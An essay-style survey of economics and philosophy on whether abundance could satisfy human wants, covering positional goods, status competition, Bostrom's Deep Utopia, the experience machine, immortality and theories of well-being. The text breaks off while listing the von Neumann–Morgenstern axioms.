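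New goods don't always create new wants. Trammell and Jones give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was very rich and died of an infection in 1836. He surely wanted to recover, but he had no antibiotic. Many of the most valuable inventions have met wants that people always had. Smartphones are a mixed case, because people had always wanted to talk to distant friends, but nobody in 1836 wanted to check a social media feed. If most of the value of new goods comes from meeting old wants, wants may not be growing as fast as the number of products.

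### Striving when the basics are free

According to Readsome's summary of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom gives three reasons why people might keep working in an age of abundance. Technology may create new goods, such as life extension or digital immortality, that could stay expensive long after food and housing are cheap. Some people are altruists who will always see more suffering to relieve or more joy to create. And people care about their rank, which abundance cannot raise for everyone.

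Longer life may be the most persuasive of the new goods, because the desire for it is hard to dismiss as frivolous. But someone who wants to stay alive needs only one more year of life each year, so the yearly cost need not grow unless an older body is more expensive to maintain.

Altruistic wants are harder to limit. Suppose 100 units a year would give anyone all they want for themselves, and a woman who already has her 100 wants everyone else to have the same. In a world of ten billion people, that takes a trillion units a year. If she cares only about the people who exist, a rich enough economy can satisfy her. But if she also wants to bring more happy people into existence, each new person needs another 100 units a year, and she has no obvious number at which to stop.

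She isn't greedy or competing with anyone, and no advertiser has fooled her. It would be strange to accuse her, as Aristotle accused the money-makers, of misunderstanding what property is for. She might have no reason to work, since machines could do the work better, but she would still have a use for more machines. Her wants do have a limit if she cares less and less about each additional life, or if she thinks the value of the world has a ceiling.

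### Endless wants with a finite total

Even if a new want always follows the last one, the total value of meeting them could be bounded, because each new want may be smaller than the one before. If meeting the first want is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the total approaches 1 but never passes it. Meeting the first ten wants would give a person 99.9% of everything she could ever gain, although infinitely many wants would remain.

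Shrinking wants don't guarantee a ceiling, though, any more than diminishing returns do. If successive wants are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total after a million wants is only about 14.4, but it eventually passes any number. Whether there is a ceiling depends on how quickly the wants shrink, which neither Hobbes nor Schopenhauer addresses.

Galbraith thought it obvious that people acquire the more important things first, which would suggest that later wants are smaller. This is plausible for a shopper choosing among goods already on sale, but less so over centuries, because people can only buy what has been invented. Rothschild, for example, could buy silk shirts but not antibiotics. Trammell's model assumes instead that each new good can add as much welfare as each old one, which is why welfare in the model can grow forever. It also assumes that people can add new goods without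 giving up old ones, which is doubtful because their waking hours are limited.

Each new want can take more resources to meet than the last, even while adding less value. Suppose a person's wants are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that the first takes one unit of resources to meet and each later one takes ten times as much as the one before. Meeting the first ten takes about 1.1 billion units. The eleventh takes ten billion more and adds less than a twentieth of one percent of the total possible value. This person would always have a use for more resources, but after meeting the first ten wants she would already have nearly all the value that resources could give her.

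## The view that some wants cannot be met for everyone at once

Even finite wants can clash, as when two runners want to win the same race. The economist Fred Hirsch thought such clashes explained why growth had disappointed people in rich countries.

### Two economies

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Hirsch divides the economy into two parts. The material economy covers anything that workers can keep producing more of per hour without lowering its quality, such as food, clothes and services that machines can take over. The positional economy covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are scarce for physical or social reasons, or that get worse as more people use them. As the material economy grows, most people can meet their basic needs and start to seek things that used to be out of reach, such as a house in the suburbs or a senior job, but there aren't enough of these for everyone.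 In the chapter "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity", Hirsch concludes that no amount of growth can satisfy the desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership.

Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, finds several kinds of limit in Hirsch's examples. Some are physical, since nobody can produce another Old Master or stretch of natural coast. People enjoy owning some goods because few others have them, so making more destroys their appeal. Crowding spoils other goods. A family moves to the edge of a city to be near open country, other families do the same, and soon a suburb stands between the first family and the fields.

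Most economists now use "positional" only for goods valued by comparison, so Tyssedal suggests calling Hirsch's wider class "fixed-supply goods". One example is a quiet beach, which people who only want to swim would compete for even in a society without envy.

If owners sell a fixed-supply good to the highest bidder, a buyer's ability to get it depends on their income relative to other buyers. Suppose a hundred families want the ten houses on a bay, and the ten richest get them. If every family's income then grows a thousandfold, the same ten families can still outbid the rest.

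Technology can move some goods out of this class, though. Hirsch took part of his idea from a 1958 essay by the economist Roy Harrod, who wrote of "oligarchic wealth" that the majority could never have. Harrod's examples included old masterpieces, the best parts of New York, and mansions and private parks, which he counted because they took so many servants to run. Robots could do the servants' work but could not make more land in Manhattan, although, as Korinek points out, high land prices have encouraged land-saving inventions such as skyscrapers. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, agrees with Hirsch that the supply of some goods is inherently limited, but finds his conclusions needlessly gloomy. Not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons, but a person who mainly wants sun and sea could be happy on another coast.

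### Rank as an end and rank as a means

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen used the term "conspicuous consumption" for spending that displays a person's wealth. *A world without work?* (Alfano and Maffettone, 2025) quotes a passage in which Veblen admits that industry might one day produce enough for everyone's comfort. But he thought that people accumulate goods mainly to outdo each other, and that "no general increase of the community's wealth" could come close to satisfying that desire.

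*Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao, 2026) defines a person's status as the share of people below them plus half the share on the same level. Under this definition, average status is always 0.5, however many levels there are, so one person can gain status only if others lose it. For example, if everyone is on one level, each person's status is 0.5. If half of them move up a level, their status rises to 0.75 and everyone else's falls to 0.25.

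Even so, some arrangements are better than others, because people differ in how much they care about status. Xiao finds that consumers as a whole do best with a full hierarchy if those who want high status pay for it and everyone gets an equal share of the money. In effect, people who want a high rank pay those who don't mind a low one. This would work less well under abundance, since people who already have everything money can buy have little reason to accept payment for a low rank.

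People are also unlikely to run out of things to compete with. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) simulated AI agents going about daily routines and varied how visible they were to each other. Social interaction turned demand for useful things into demand for status symbols, and a higher price could make a good more popular. This happened even with goods invented for the study, so the agents weren't simply repeating what they had learned about famous brands. But they may still have learned from human writing that expensive things impress people, so the simulation is weak evidence about how people behave.

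But people often want rank for what it brings. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, gives the example of schools. A family that doesn't keep pace with its community's spending on housing has to send its children to below-average schools, so it has good reason to spend more even if it envies nobody.

Abundance could help parents who want a school where their children will learn a lot, since cheap tutors and good buildings might provide one for every child. But parents who want their children to get ahead of other children can't all succeed. Tyssedal imagines ten candidates for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If all ten get another degree, seven will still miss out on the jobs.

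Most schooling has both kinds of value. Hirsch's son Donald notes, in reflections published with the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, that a better-educated workforce can make everyone more prosperous even while its members compete for the best jobs.

### An arms race in working hours

Frank asks readers to choose between two worlds. In one, they have a 4,000-square-foot house and everyone else has 6,000 square feet. In the other, they have 3,000 and everyone else has 2,000. Most people, he says, choose the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks of holiday while others get six, and two weeks while others get one, most take the four weeks. (Researchers have since studied such choices more carefully.)

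If people compare houses more than holidays, each of them has a reason to give up free time for a bigger house, but when they all do it, nobody's house ranks any higher than before. Frank compares them to rival countries that keep buying weapons and end up no safer. Donald Hirsch saw something similar in London, where couples with two good incomes often didn't feel privileged because they were competing with each other for the same houses.

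A small model shows how this works. Suppose that an hour's work buys one unit of consumption, so that c stands for both hours and consumption, and that each person's utility is

ln c + a ln(c / average c) − kc

The first term is the logarithmic curve from earlier. The second is positive for someone who consumes more than average and negative for someone who consumes less, and *a* measures how much people care about that difference. The last term is the burden of working, at *k* per hour.

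One person is too small a part of society to change the average, so each person treats it as fixed. An extra hour of work then adds (1 + a)/c to a person's utility and subtracts k, so everyone works (1 + a)/k hours. But when everyone works the same hours, everyone is at the average and the second term is zero, so they would all have been better off working 1/k hours.

With a = 0.5 and k = 0.025, everyone would be best off if all worked 40 hours a week, but each person chooses to work 60.

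| Own hours | Everyone else's hours | Own utility |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 2.69 |
| 60 | 40 | 2.80 |
| 40 | 60 | 2.49 |
| 60 | 60 | 2.59 |

A person gains by working 60 hours whatever the others do. But when everyone works 60, they are as badly off as if they had all stayed at 40 and lost 9% of their consumption. Frank therefore defends income tax as a way to limit this competition. In this model, a tax of one third on earnings would bring everyone back to 40 hours if the government returned the money in equal shares.

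Now suppose that machines let an hour's work buy 1,000 times as much. Everyone's utility rises by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The relative term doesn't change, because c and the average have both grown by the same factor. Everyone still works 60 hours. Someone who consumed half the average before still does, and the relative term still lowers their utility by 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35.

That loss is small next to a gain of 6.9, so in this example even people at the bottom benefit greatly from abundance. But the example assumes that utility keeps rising logarithmically with goods. If the first term is the bounded curve c/(1 + c) instead, a person with 60 units can gain less than 0.02 from any further quantity of goods, while moving from half the average to the average still adds 0.35 to utility, so rank is nearly all that is left for such people to compete for.

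As evidence of this race, Frank cites the growth of the median new house in the United States, from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001. He says this is more than twice the growth that traditional theories predict, and that each income group was responding to the bigger houses of the group just above it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because buyers of new houses may be richer than the median earner, and incomes at the top grew much faster than the median.

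The overwork would also stop if everyone's income came from machines, since nobody could get ahead by working longer. People who still wanted to get ahead would have to find another way.

### When every product is free

Alfano and Maffettone try to work out what that other way would be. They imagine an "all you can want machine", which materialises any product at no cost. At first only some people have one, but eventually everyone does, and the price of everything it makes falls to zero. Prada trainers, which they say sell for €870 a pair, then impress nobody, because anyone can have an identical pair.

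One argument is that people who care about status would turn to whatever was still scarce, and that human time always will be, because nobody has more than 24 hours in a day. Something like this has already happened with clothes and furniture, where handmade versions became luxuries once machines made ordinary ones cheap. So even when machines can make everything, people would pay each other to cook, sew and perform. Because free goods would be useless as wages, they would in the end be exchanging their own time for other people's, probably using money to keep track.

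This is encouraging for anyone worried about jobs, the problem Alfano and Maffettone set out to address, but much less so for anyone hoping that abundance will satisfy people. An hour of someone's undivided attention takes an hour of that person's time, so people cannot on average receive more such hours than they give. If everyone wants a human cook to themselves for three hours a day, the average person has to spend three hours a day cooking for somebody else. A singer can perform for a thousand people at once, but then the performance is no longer exclusive.

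The argument assumes that people will keep displaying status through what they consume, though they might compete at chess instead. It also assumes, as Alfano and Maffettone acknowledge, that the machine can't copy human beings. Even without copying people, machines may be able to fake the signal. One of Alfano and Maffettone's own examples is a British shirtmaker that offers embroidered initials on shirts that aren't handmade, to make them look handmade.

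Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect people to deal with fakes by using cryptography to prove where a product came from and whether a human was involved. They call this part of the future economy the "status games economy", and predict that verified human involvement will become a luxury because it is inefficient. They describe the scarcity in it as manufactured. A society could remove scarcity of this kind, for example by deciding not to limit the number of copies of a digital picture, but it cannot add hours to the day. They offer no data for these forecasts.

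In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas predicts that as AI makes ordinary products cheap, rich countries will spend more on a "relational sector" in which the human provider is part of what people pay for. This sector includes teachers, nurses and therapists as well as artists. One of his reasons is that people want things more when others want them and can't have them. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people offered about twice as much for a product after learning that some participants, chosen at random, would not be able to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone. Imas and Graelin Mandel later found that making an art print exclusive raised its value by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI had been involved.

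However, much of the relational sector has little to do with exclusion. A patient who wants a kind nurse isn't trying to outrank the other patients. Everyone could have enough of this care if people were willing to give as much as they wanted to receive.

A larger experiment found no general preference for human work. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran three studies with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and an AI designed other games on its own. Buyers offered more for the AI's games, by 6.8 cents when they didn't know who had designed a game and by 6.0 cents when they did. The change from 6.8 to 6.0 cents could easily be due to chance. This counts against the idea that people will pay extra for anything with a human behind it. It is much weaker evidence about status, because people don't play one-minute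 games to impress others, and even the "human" games relied on AI for their code.

Korinek gives another reason for doubt. As AI services improve, people who insist on being served by a human will have to give up more quality, so fewer may insist. And in a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell observes that the rich have always spent a larger share of their money on human performers than the poor have, yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages, spend almost nothing on them. He thinks this is mostly because inventors kept producing other things to buy. If that continues, human time may never become the main luxury. Rivalry wouldn't necessarily decline, though, because a new product can be a status symbol while it is scarce.

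### Conflicts that have nothing to do with rank

Some wants, such as the desire for power over other people, would conflict even if nobody compared themselves with anyone else. If Anna wants to decide how Ben lives, and Ben wants to decide for himself, no quantity of goods will satisfy them both. Obedient robots would be enough for Anna if she only wanted things done, but not if she wanted a person to obey her. Augustine, whom Imas cites, thought that a lust for mastery was a basic part of human desire.

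Leadership is a milder case. If a leader needs ten human followers, at most one person in eleven can lead at any moment. People can take turns, and someone who follows at work can run the local choir. But Hirsch thought people enjoy leadership less when they have to share it.

Love for a particular person is harder to provide for. Two men may love the same woman, who can marry only one of them and may not want either. A perfect robot copy would not satisfy a man who wants the woman herself. Even without a rival, he might never get what he wants, because he also wants her to choose him freely.

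People also have opposed wishes about the world in general. If one person wants a valley to stay wild and another wants to build a town there, enough land would let each have a valley. But if a woman wants nobody anywhere to kill animals for sport and a man wants to hunt for sport, no amount of land can satisfy both. Scarcity isn't the obstacle, because her wish is limited and granting it would take almost no resources.

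Technology can resolve some of these disputes. Meat grown without animals could satisfy both people who object to slaughter and people who simply like steak. But technology can also start new disputes, because people have little reason to fight over whether to redesign their descendants or settle other planets until someone can do so.

### Many ladders

A common reply to Veblen is that a society can have many separate status rankings. A poor man may be the best angler in his town and care more about that. Frank himself says that people mostly compare themselves with those around them, and he thinks this already affects how the labour market sets pay. Workers who value high rank can join a firm where they will be among the best, and accept less pay than their work is worth. Their less productive colleagues get more than their work is worth, to compensate them for ranking lower.

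In a single ranking, only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. With ten unrelated rankings, about 65% of people would be in the top tenth of at least one, and with thirty, about 96% would. These figures are too high because real rankings are often related, since money, health and good looks tend to help with several things. Still, the wish to be good at something is much easier to satisfy for everyone than the wish to be rich compared with others.

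In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that progress alone would not give everyone self-esteem. People judge themselves by the qualities in which they differ, so nobody is proud of being able to speak. If everyone rose to the level of Aristotle or Goethe, it would no longer seem impressive. Nozick thought the most promising remedy was for people to disagree about which qualities matter, but he doubted that any central effort could bring this about. He also said a person would still need to do well at something that at least some others value.

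Adding more status ladders also wouldn't help someone who cares about one in particular. The best chess player in a village knows that grandmasters exist, and if she wants to be world champion, winning a gardening prize won't satisfy that desire.

### What people seek through status

In *Inequality and the competence gap*, the management adviser Dellanna (2026) accepts that status is scarce but argues that the things people seek through it are not. A man who is confident that he can make good friends and find love will care less about his rank, and Dellanna thinks cheap AI coaching could give many more people that confidence.

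This is plausible for friendship, since two people can become friends without taking anything from a third. It is less plausible when people compete for the same partner or job, because if all of them get equally good coaching, the same person is still likely to win. Dellanna offers no evidence that people would lose interest in status once they had the things it now helps them get. Alfano and Maffettone cite a 2015 review of psychological research by Anderson and colleagues, which concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental motive and that people also pursue status for its own sake. If so, someone with close friends and a happy marriage may still mind having low status.

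## Whether a good life has an upper limit

People can get everything they ask for and still live badly, and minding that others outrank them doesn't prevent them from living very well. How far abundance could improve a life depends on what makes a life go well. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) restates Aristotle's view that wealth is only a means, but philosophers disagree about what wealth is a means to.

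### Three theories of well-being

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of what makes a life go well into three families, a division that is now standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. Objective list theorists think that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better in their own right, not merely because people enjoy or want them.

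The hedonist Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. On his view, a limit on how good any hour can feel doesn't limit how good a life can be, because a life can contain more hours. Oddly, this implies that a long enough life of faint pleasure is better than a fulfilled human life. In a thought experiment from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soul waiting to be born can have eighty years as a fulfilled human being or a life of any length as an oyster that feels only a faint pleasure. Suppose the human's waking hours are worth 5 units each on average and each of the oyster's hours is worth a thousandth of a unit. Eighty years of sixteen-hour days come to about 2.3 million units, and the oyster passes that total after about 267,000 years.

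Many people say they would choose a human life over an oyster's, however long the oyster lived. One explanation, John Stuart Mill's, is that some pleasures are better in kind, so no amount of animal pleasure equals the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Critics have long replied that if nobility makes a pleasure better, something besides pleasantness matters and Mill is no longer a hedonist. Another explanation is that the total value of a monotonous pleasure levels off below the value of a good human life, much as the curve x/(1+x) levels off below 1. A hedonist who accepts either explanation can't claim that enough extra years will always make up for a dull life.

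For desire theorists, whether a good life has an upper limit depends on how they count satisfied desires. If every satisfied desire adds something, a life can keep improving as long as new desires keep arising and being satisfied. But Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure and causes a strong desire for itself every morning, with a free supply for life. Ten years on the drug would satisfy about 3,650 desires, and it is hard to believe that this would improve anyone's life. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, such as not being an addict. Someone who had only a few such desires, and satisfied them all, might then have nothing left to gain.

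Others count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed. John Rawls's example is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. Abundance could let her do this for as long as she wants, and some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her. Those who reject that conclusion will find it no easier to believe that a machine designed to have easily satisfied desires has a good life.

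The Skidelskys' seven basic goods are an example of an objective list. Whether a good life defined by such a list has an upper limit depends on which goods are on it, since a person can be perfectly healthy but presumably can't know everything.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines an invention about which these theories lead to different conclusions. Neuroscientists can stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks she is writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She can choose her experiences from a large library, and once inside she won't know that they aren't real. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody outside needs her.

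If all that matters is how a life feels, a person should plug into Nozick's experience machine, which would give her any experiences she wanted. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we want to actually do things, not just seem to do them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. In 1989 he added that we wouldn't wish our children a happy life that rested on deceptions they never discovered, with friends who only pretended to admire their work and a spouse who was secretly unfaithful.

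No economy could supply better experiences than the experience machine, so it is a good test of whether abundance could be enough. If hedonism is true, abundance could be enough. On a desire theory, the answer depends on what each person wants. The machine can satisfy someone who wants only the experience of writing a novel, but not someone who wants to actually write one. On most objective-list theories, the machine is not enough because it can only simulate goods such as friendship.

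The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in a study by Dan Weijers declined to plug into the machine, as did 71% in a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether they would plug in. Of the 1,642 who answered, 77% said no and 13% said yes, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

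But people may be refusing partly because they dislike change. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in such a machine, only 13% of those given one version of the question chose to leave it for reality. Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life inside, and 55% chose the machine for her. About a third of the people who refused in his original test also seem to have ignored the instructions, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

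These results weaken Nozick's argument without reversing it. If people judged lives only by how they feel, nearly everyone should have chosen the machine, but only 55% did. The philosopher Roger Crisp avoids the problem of change by comparing two lives that feel exactly alike, one real and one inside a machine. In a test by Richard Rowland, more than 90% of participants preferred the real life for a stranger. But Rowland didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist would give.

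Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel better without changing how they perceive the world. The share choosing pleasure rose from 29% with the machine to 53% with the pill. Many of those who refuse the machine may therefore accept artificial happiness if they can keep living in the real world. An abundant society could probably offer that more easily than the machine.

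### Beyond the human range

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) conclude that a conscious computer program, if such programs are possible, could get vastly more well-being than a human being from the same resources. Their reasons help separate limits that come from human biology from limits that might apply to any mind.

Human pleasure evolved to make our ancestors reproduce, not to make them happy. Hunger regulates the pleasure of eating, and libido regulates the pleasure of sex. Boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure people take in anything repeated or constant, and the pleasure of high status is scarce by nature. Goods alone therefore can't keep increasing a person's pleasure. However much cake someone has, their appetite limits how much they can enjoy it, and they would need to change their brain to enjoy it more.

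Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could be free of these limits. More speculatively, they suggest that such minds could feel pleasures more intense than any human pleasure. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, but no single meal or mating helps it reproduce nearly as much per second, since starving takes weeks. If the intensity of a feeling reflects how strongly it drives behaviour, evolution had reason to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. An engineer who didn't care about reproduction could build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst pains.

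This argument is plausible, but it only gives a reason to expect that pleasures could become as strong as the worst pains. Shulman and Bostrom say only that bliss further outside human experience might be possible. They consider the objection that no pleasure could be greater than one that drives out every other concern, and reply that a larger mind, being "more conscious", could contain more of it. If so, the upper limit of a good life for a hedonist depends on how large a mind can get, but nobody knows how to measure amounts of consciousness.

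A digital mind could also live faster. On better hardware, it might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year, and over a wide range of speeds, doubling its speed would take nearly twice the hardware. Money can't give a human longer days, but it would buy a digital mind more hours of experience at a nearly constant price until the mind approached the limits of the technology.

Desire theorists can't easily say whether a machine's wants could be stronger than ours. Multiplying someone's utility function by a thousand changes none of her choices, so her choices can't show that she wants things a thousand times as much as her neighbour does. If a theorist puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, everyone has the same ceiling, but only because the theorist chose that scale. If emotional intensity counts, a machine with more intense emotions than ours might gain more from getting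 what it wants.

Shulman and Bostrom also argue that many goods on the usual lists allow extreme degrees:

- **Friendship** might consist of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and a digital mind could have more of each, with more friends and for longer.
- **Achievement**, on an account by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, is greater when someone reaches a difficult goal through plans that divide into ever more intricate sub-plans. There is no such thing as the most intricate plan.
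- **Moral virtue** could be perfect in a mind that always knew what was right and always wanted to do it.

The last example counts against the idea that well-being is unlimited. A mind that never does wrong can't improve its record, so this part of a good life would have a ceiling. The other two examples don't prove that well-being is unlimited, because a ten-thousandth close friend might add much less to a life than the tenth did. Shulman and Bostrom make a good case that human lives fall well short of the best possible life, but they don't show that a better life is always possible.

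It also isn't clear how much of this is available to people alive today. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a radical change to a human mind might destroy the person's identity, so a life that requires such a change could be wonderful without benefiting the person who underwent it.

### Living without end

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a long enough life would run into this problem without any engineering. His 1973 paper "The Makropulos Case" is named after a Karel Čapek play in which the heroine drinks an elixir that gives her three hundred extra years. By the end she is bored and cold, nothing gives her joy, and she refuses a second dose.

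Williams distinguishes desires that are conditional on being alive from categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. A woman may want food whenever she is hungry, but that doesn't give her a reason to go on living. Wanting to finish a book or look after her child does. Williams argues that an immortal person would sooner or later run out of categorical desires if her character stayed the same. If her character changed enough to give her new ones, it would be hard to see why she should care now about that future person, or whether that person would still be her.

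According to Gorman's *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, the argument requires that each categorical desire run out in a finite time and that a given person could pursue only a finite number of them. Someone who pursued a thousand such desires one after another, for thirty years each, would exhaust them after 30,000 years and have none left for the rest of an endless life.

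Both assumptions are doubtful. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and might never finish, and reports that other philosophers say the same about love and self-improvement. New projects also keep appearing, since people keep writing new books to read. As for identity, the philosopher Aaron Smuts says Williams overlooks lives in which categorical desires overlap and gradually replace each other, as most people's already do. For example, a seven-year-old girl wants to grow up even though she will have different interests at forty.

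The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in the article "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He says some pleasures exhaust themselves, but others, such as good food, sex and music, are repeatable. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) adds the important qualification that people have to space these pleasures out. Someone who ate the same wonderful dinner every night would soon tire of it, but that is a reason to vary the menu rather than to stop living. Fischer sees no reason why well-spaced pleasures should ever stop being enjoyable. Bostrom's remark about the 162,330th cup of tea makes the same point.

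Williams could answer that a desire for dinner is conditional on being alive, so an endless series of dinners might make an immortal life pleasant without giving anyone a reason to continue it. But whether a desire is conditional depends on the person. Some people want to hear music only if they are going to be alive anyway, but a man who wants to stay alive so that he can hear more music has a categorical desire, which he can satisfy every evening without using it up.

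Forgetting could renew other pleasures. In *goldfish pool immortality* (2014), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines ornamental carp whose memories last thirty seconds, so everything they meet on each lap of the pool seems new. A hedonist could count the pleasure of every lap towards the total. But a woman who forgot Shakespeare every century so that she could read him afresh would never have more than a century's worth of knowledge. If a good life is judged by a list of goods that includes knowledge, the good in her life would still have a limit.

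Fischer also asks why an immortal life has to be free of boredom when ordinary lives aren't. Gorman answers that Williams meant a permanent condition, the emotional response to having no projects left, rather than passing dullness. Gorman thinks whether this would happen depends on a person's psychology, so some people might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

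That advice is sensible for anyone who could not later give up immortality. But the opera's heroine could refuse the elixir, and people with access to life-extending medicine could presumably stop taking it, so they could accept another century without committing to live forever. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, about 45% said they would choose immortality, a result recorded on the forecasting site Metaculus in *PhilPapers survey mini-series* (Tamay, 2019).

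### When nothing needs doing

Williams worried about people who have already done everything worth doing. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom worries about people of any age who find that nothing they do makes a difference, because machines could do it better. Nozick touched on this in 1974 when, after the experience machine, he imagined a "result machine" that brings about in the real world any result its user would have produced. He was most disturbed by such machines' "living of our lives for us". Robots that can do everything would be close to result machines.

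In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two versions of the problem. "Shallow redundancy" means that machines have taken everyone's job. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy the arts, games, nature and conversation could deal with that fairly well. "Deep redundancy" means that effort has lost its point in private life too. If tiny robots could exercise a woman's body while she slept, and brain editing could give her a new language, she would not need to jog to get fit or study to learn the language.

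In the podcast interview *The path to utopia* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), Bostrom says that the things people have to do, such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth, give a life its shape, much as an exoskeleton does for an insect. The first replacement he suggests for them is pleasure. He thinks people who look down on a life of pure pleasure might change their minds if they could sample what advanced technology would offer. He would add "experience texture", his term for taking pleasure in something worth contemplating, such as beauty or truth.

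A person could have all of this while lying still. To give her a reason to act, Bostrom suggests artificial purposes like those people already adopt in games. Nobody needs a golf ball to be in a hole, and a golfer who wanted only that could carry it there, but the rules forbid it, which gives the effort a point. In a world full of shortcuts, people would have to choose goals that rule them out for their effort to have a point.

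Bostrom argues that people who would find such goals fake can get real ones from each other. If Anna cares about what Ben wants, and Ben wants Anna to do something herself, then no machine can do it for her. Bostrom admits that this sounds contrived when stated so simply, but thinks subtler versions are common. For example, a tradition may survive only if people perform its rituals themselves instead of sending robots. His host, Spencer Greenberg, adds that a wedding speech written by an AI would disappoint the couple, however good it was. Bostrom also suspects that urgent problems now keep us from noticing many "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors.

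The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten doubts that even sport would survive. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much he would lift, there would be little suspense, and if people could buy better bodies, the richest would win. Rules could forbid such enhancements, but the reviewer thinks an unfair advantage would be hard to define. People still enjoy chess long after computers became unbeatable, which is somewhat reassuring, but games between humans are still unpredictable, so chess doesn't show whether sport would survive being predictable. The reviewer prefers one of Bostrom's own suggestions, which is to set aside zones where the machines won't rescue anyone and a climber can die.

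The wedding speech seems the most convincing of these cases, since nobody has to invent a rule or pretend. It works because the couple care who wrote the speech. Such purposes therefore depend on other people's attention and affection, which machines can't produce more of for anyone. They are smaller than curing a disease, but as the reviewer says, most people today don't change the world either.

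Bostrom finds the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's view harder to answer. Metz thinks a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value, and someone whose every effort is redundant produces nothing. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good, which utopia would make easier. Hammerton finds this discussion effective, but complains that Bostrom never systematically defends his theory of meaning against its rivals. He also doesn't explain how to weigh the pleasures of utopia against a loss of meaning, so we can't tell whether the pleasures would make up for the loss.

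Whether utopia is better than an ordinary good life can depend on how pleasure and meaning are combined. Suppose an ordinary good life scores 10 for pleasure and 10 for meaning, and a life in utopia scores 100 and 2. If the two scores are added, utopia comes out ahead, 102 to 20. If pleasure can contribute at most 15, utopia falls behind, 17 to 20. If a life is only as good as its weaker part, utopia is behind again, 2 to 10. Making the pleasures ten times as intense would raise utopia's overall score only in the first case.

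### Which lives abundance could complete

A hedonist can accept that abundance would be enough, as long as it includes the means to change people's brains. Without those means, boredom and tolerance would reduce much of the pleasure that new goods could give. Even with those means, people could have enough pleasure without having the most possible, since longer lives or larger minds might hold more.

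On a desire theory, whether abundance is enough depends on what a person wants. It could fully satisfy someone who wants comfort, music and a long life, but not someone who wants the world to need them. Nor could it fully satisfy someone who wants to be champion, unless everyone else was content to lose.

On an objective list theory, material abundance isn't enough for a good life. It can supply medicine, teachers and free time, and remove many of the obstacles that poverty creates, but people still have to form friendships and gain understanding themselves. Critics call such theories elitist, because they imply that a contented man who watches television all day is missing something even if he doesn't want it. Some philosophers therefore prefer a hybrid theory, on which knowledge or friendship makes a person's life better only if he also enjoys it or wants it. This theory doesn't imply that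 he would be better off with friends he can't stand, but abundance still isn't enough, because he has to have the friendships and also enjoy or want them.

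## The argument from gambles that rational preferences are bounded

Some decision theorists argue that anyone with consistent preferences must have an upper limit on how much she values any outcome, whatever she wants, because without one her preferences among some gambles would be inconsistent. They are trying to avoid the question of what makes a life good, which philosophers have to answer when they ask whether a life could keep getting better.

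### How gambles fix a scale

Choices among gambles, unlike choices among sure things, can reveal whether a person's utility is bounded. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives the example of a woman who likes the aquarium more than the park, and the park more than staying home. If a coin flip between the aquarium and home is as good to her as the park for certain, then the aquarium's advantage over home is twice the park's. If a one-in-ten chance of the aquarium, and otherwise home, is as good to her as the park, then its advantage is ten times the park's.

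John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, proved that such a scale exists for anyone who meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: faced with any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent.
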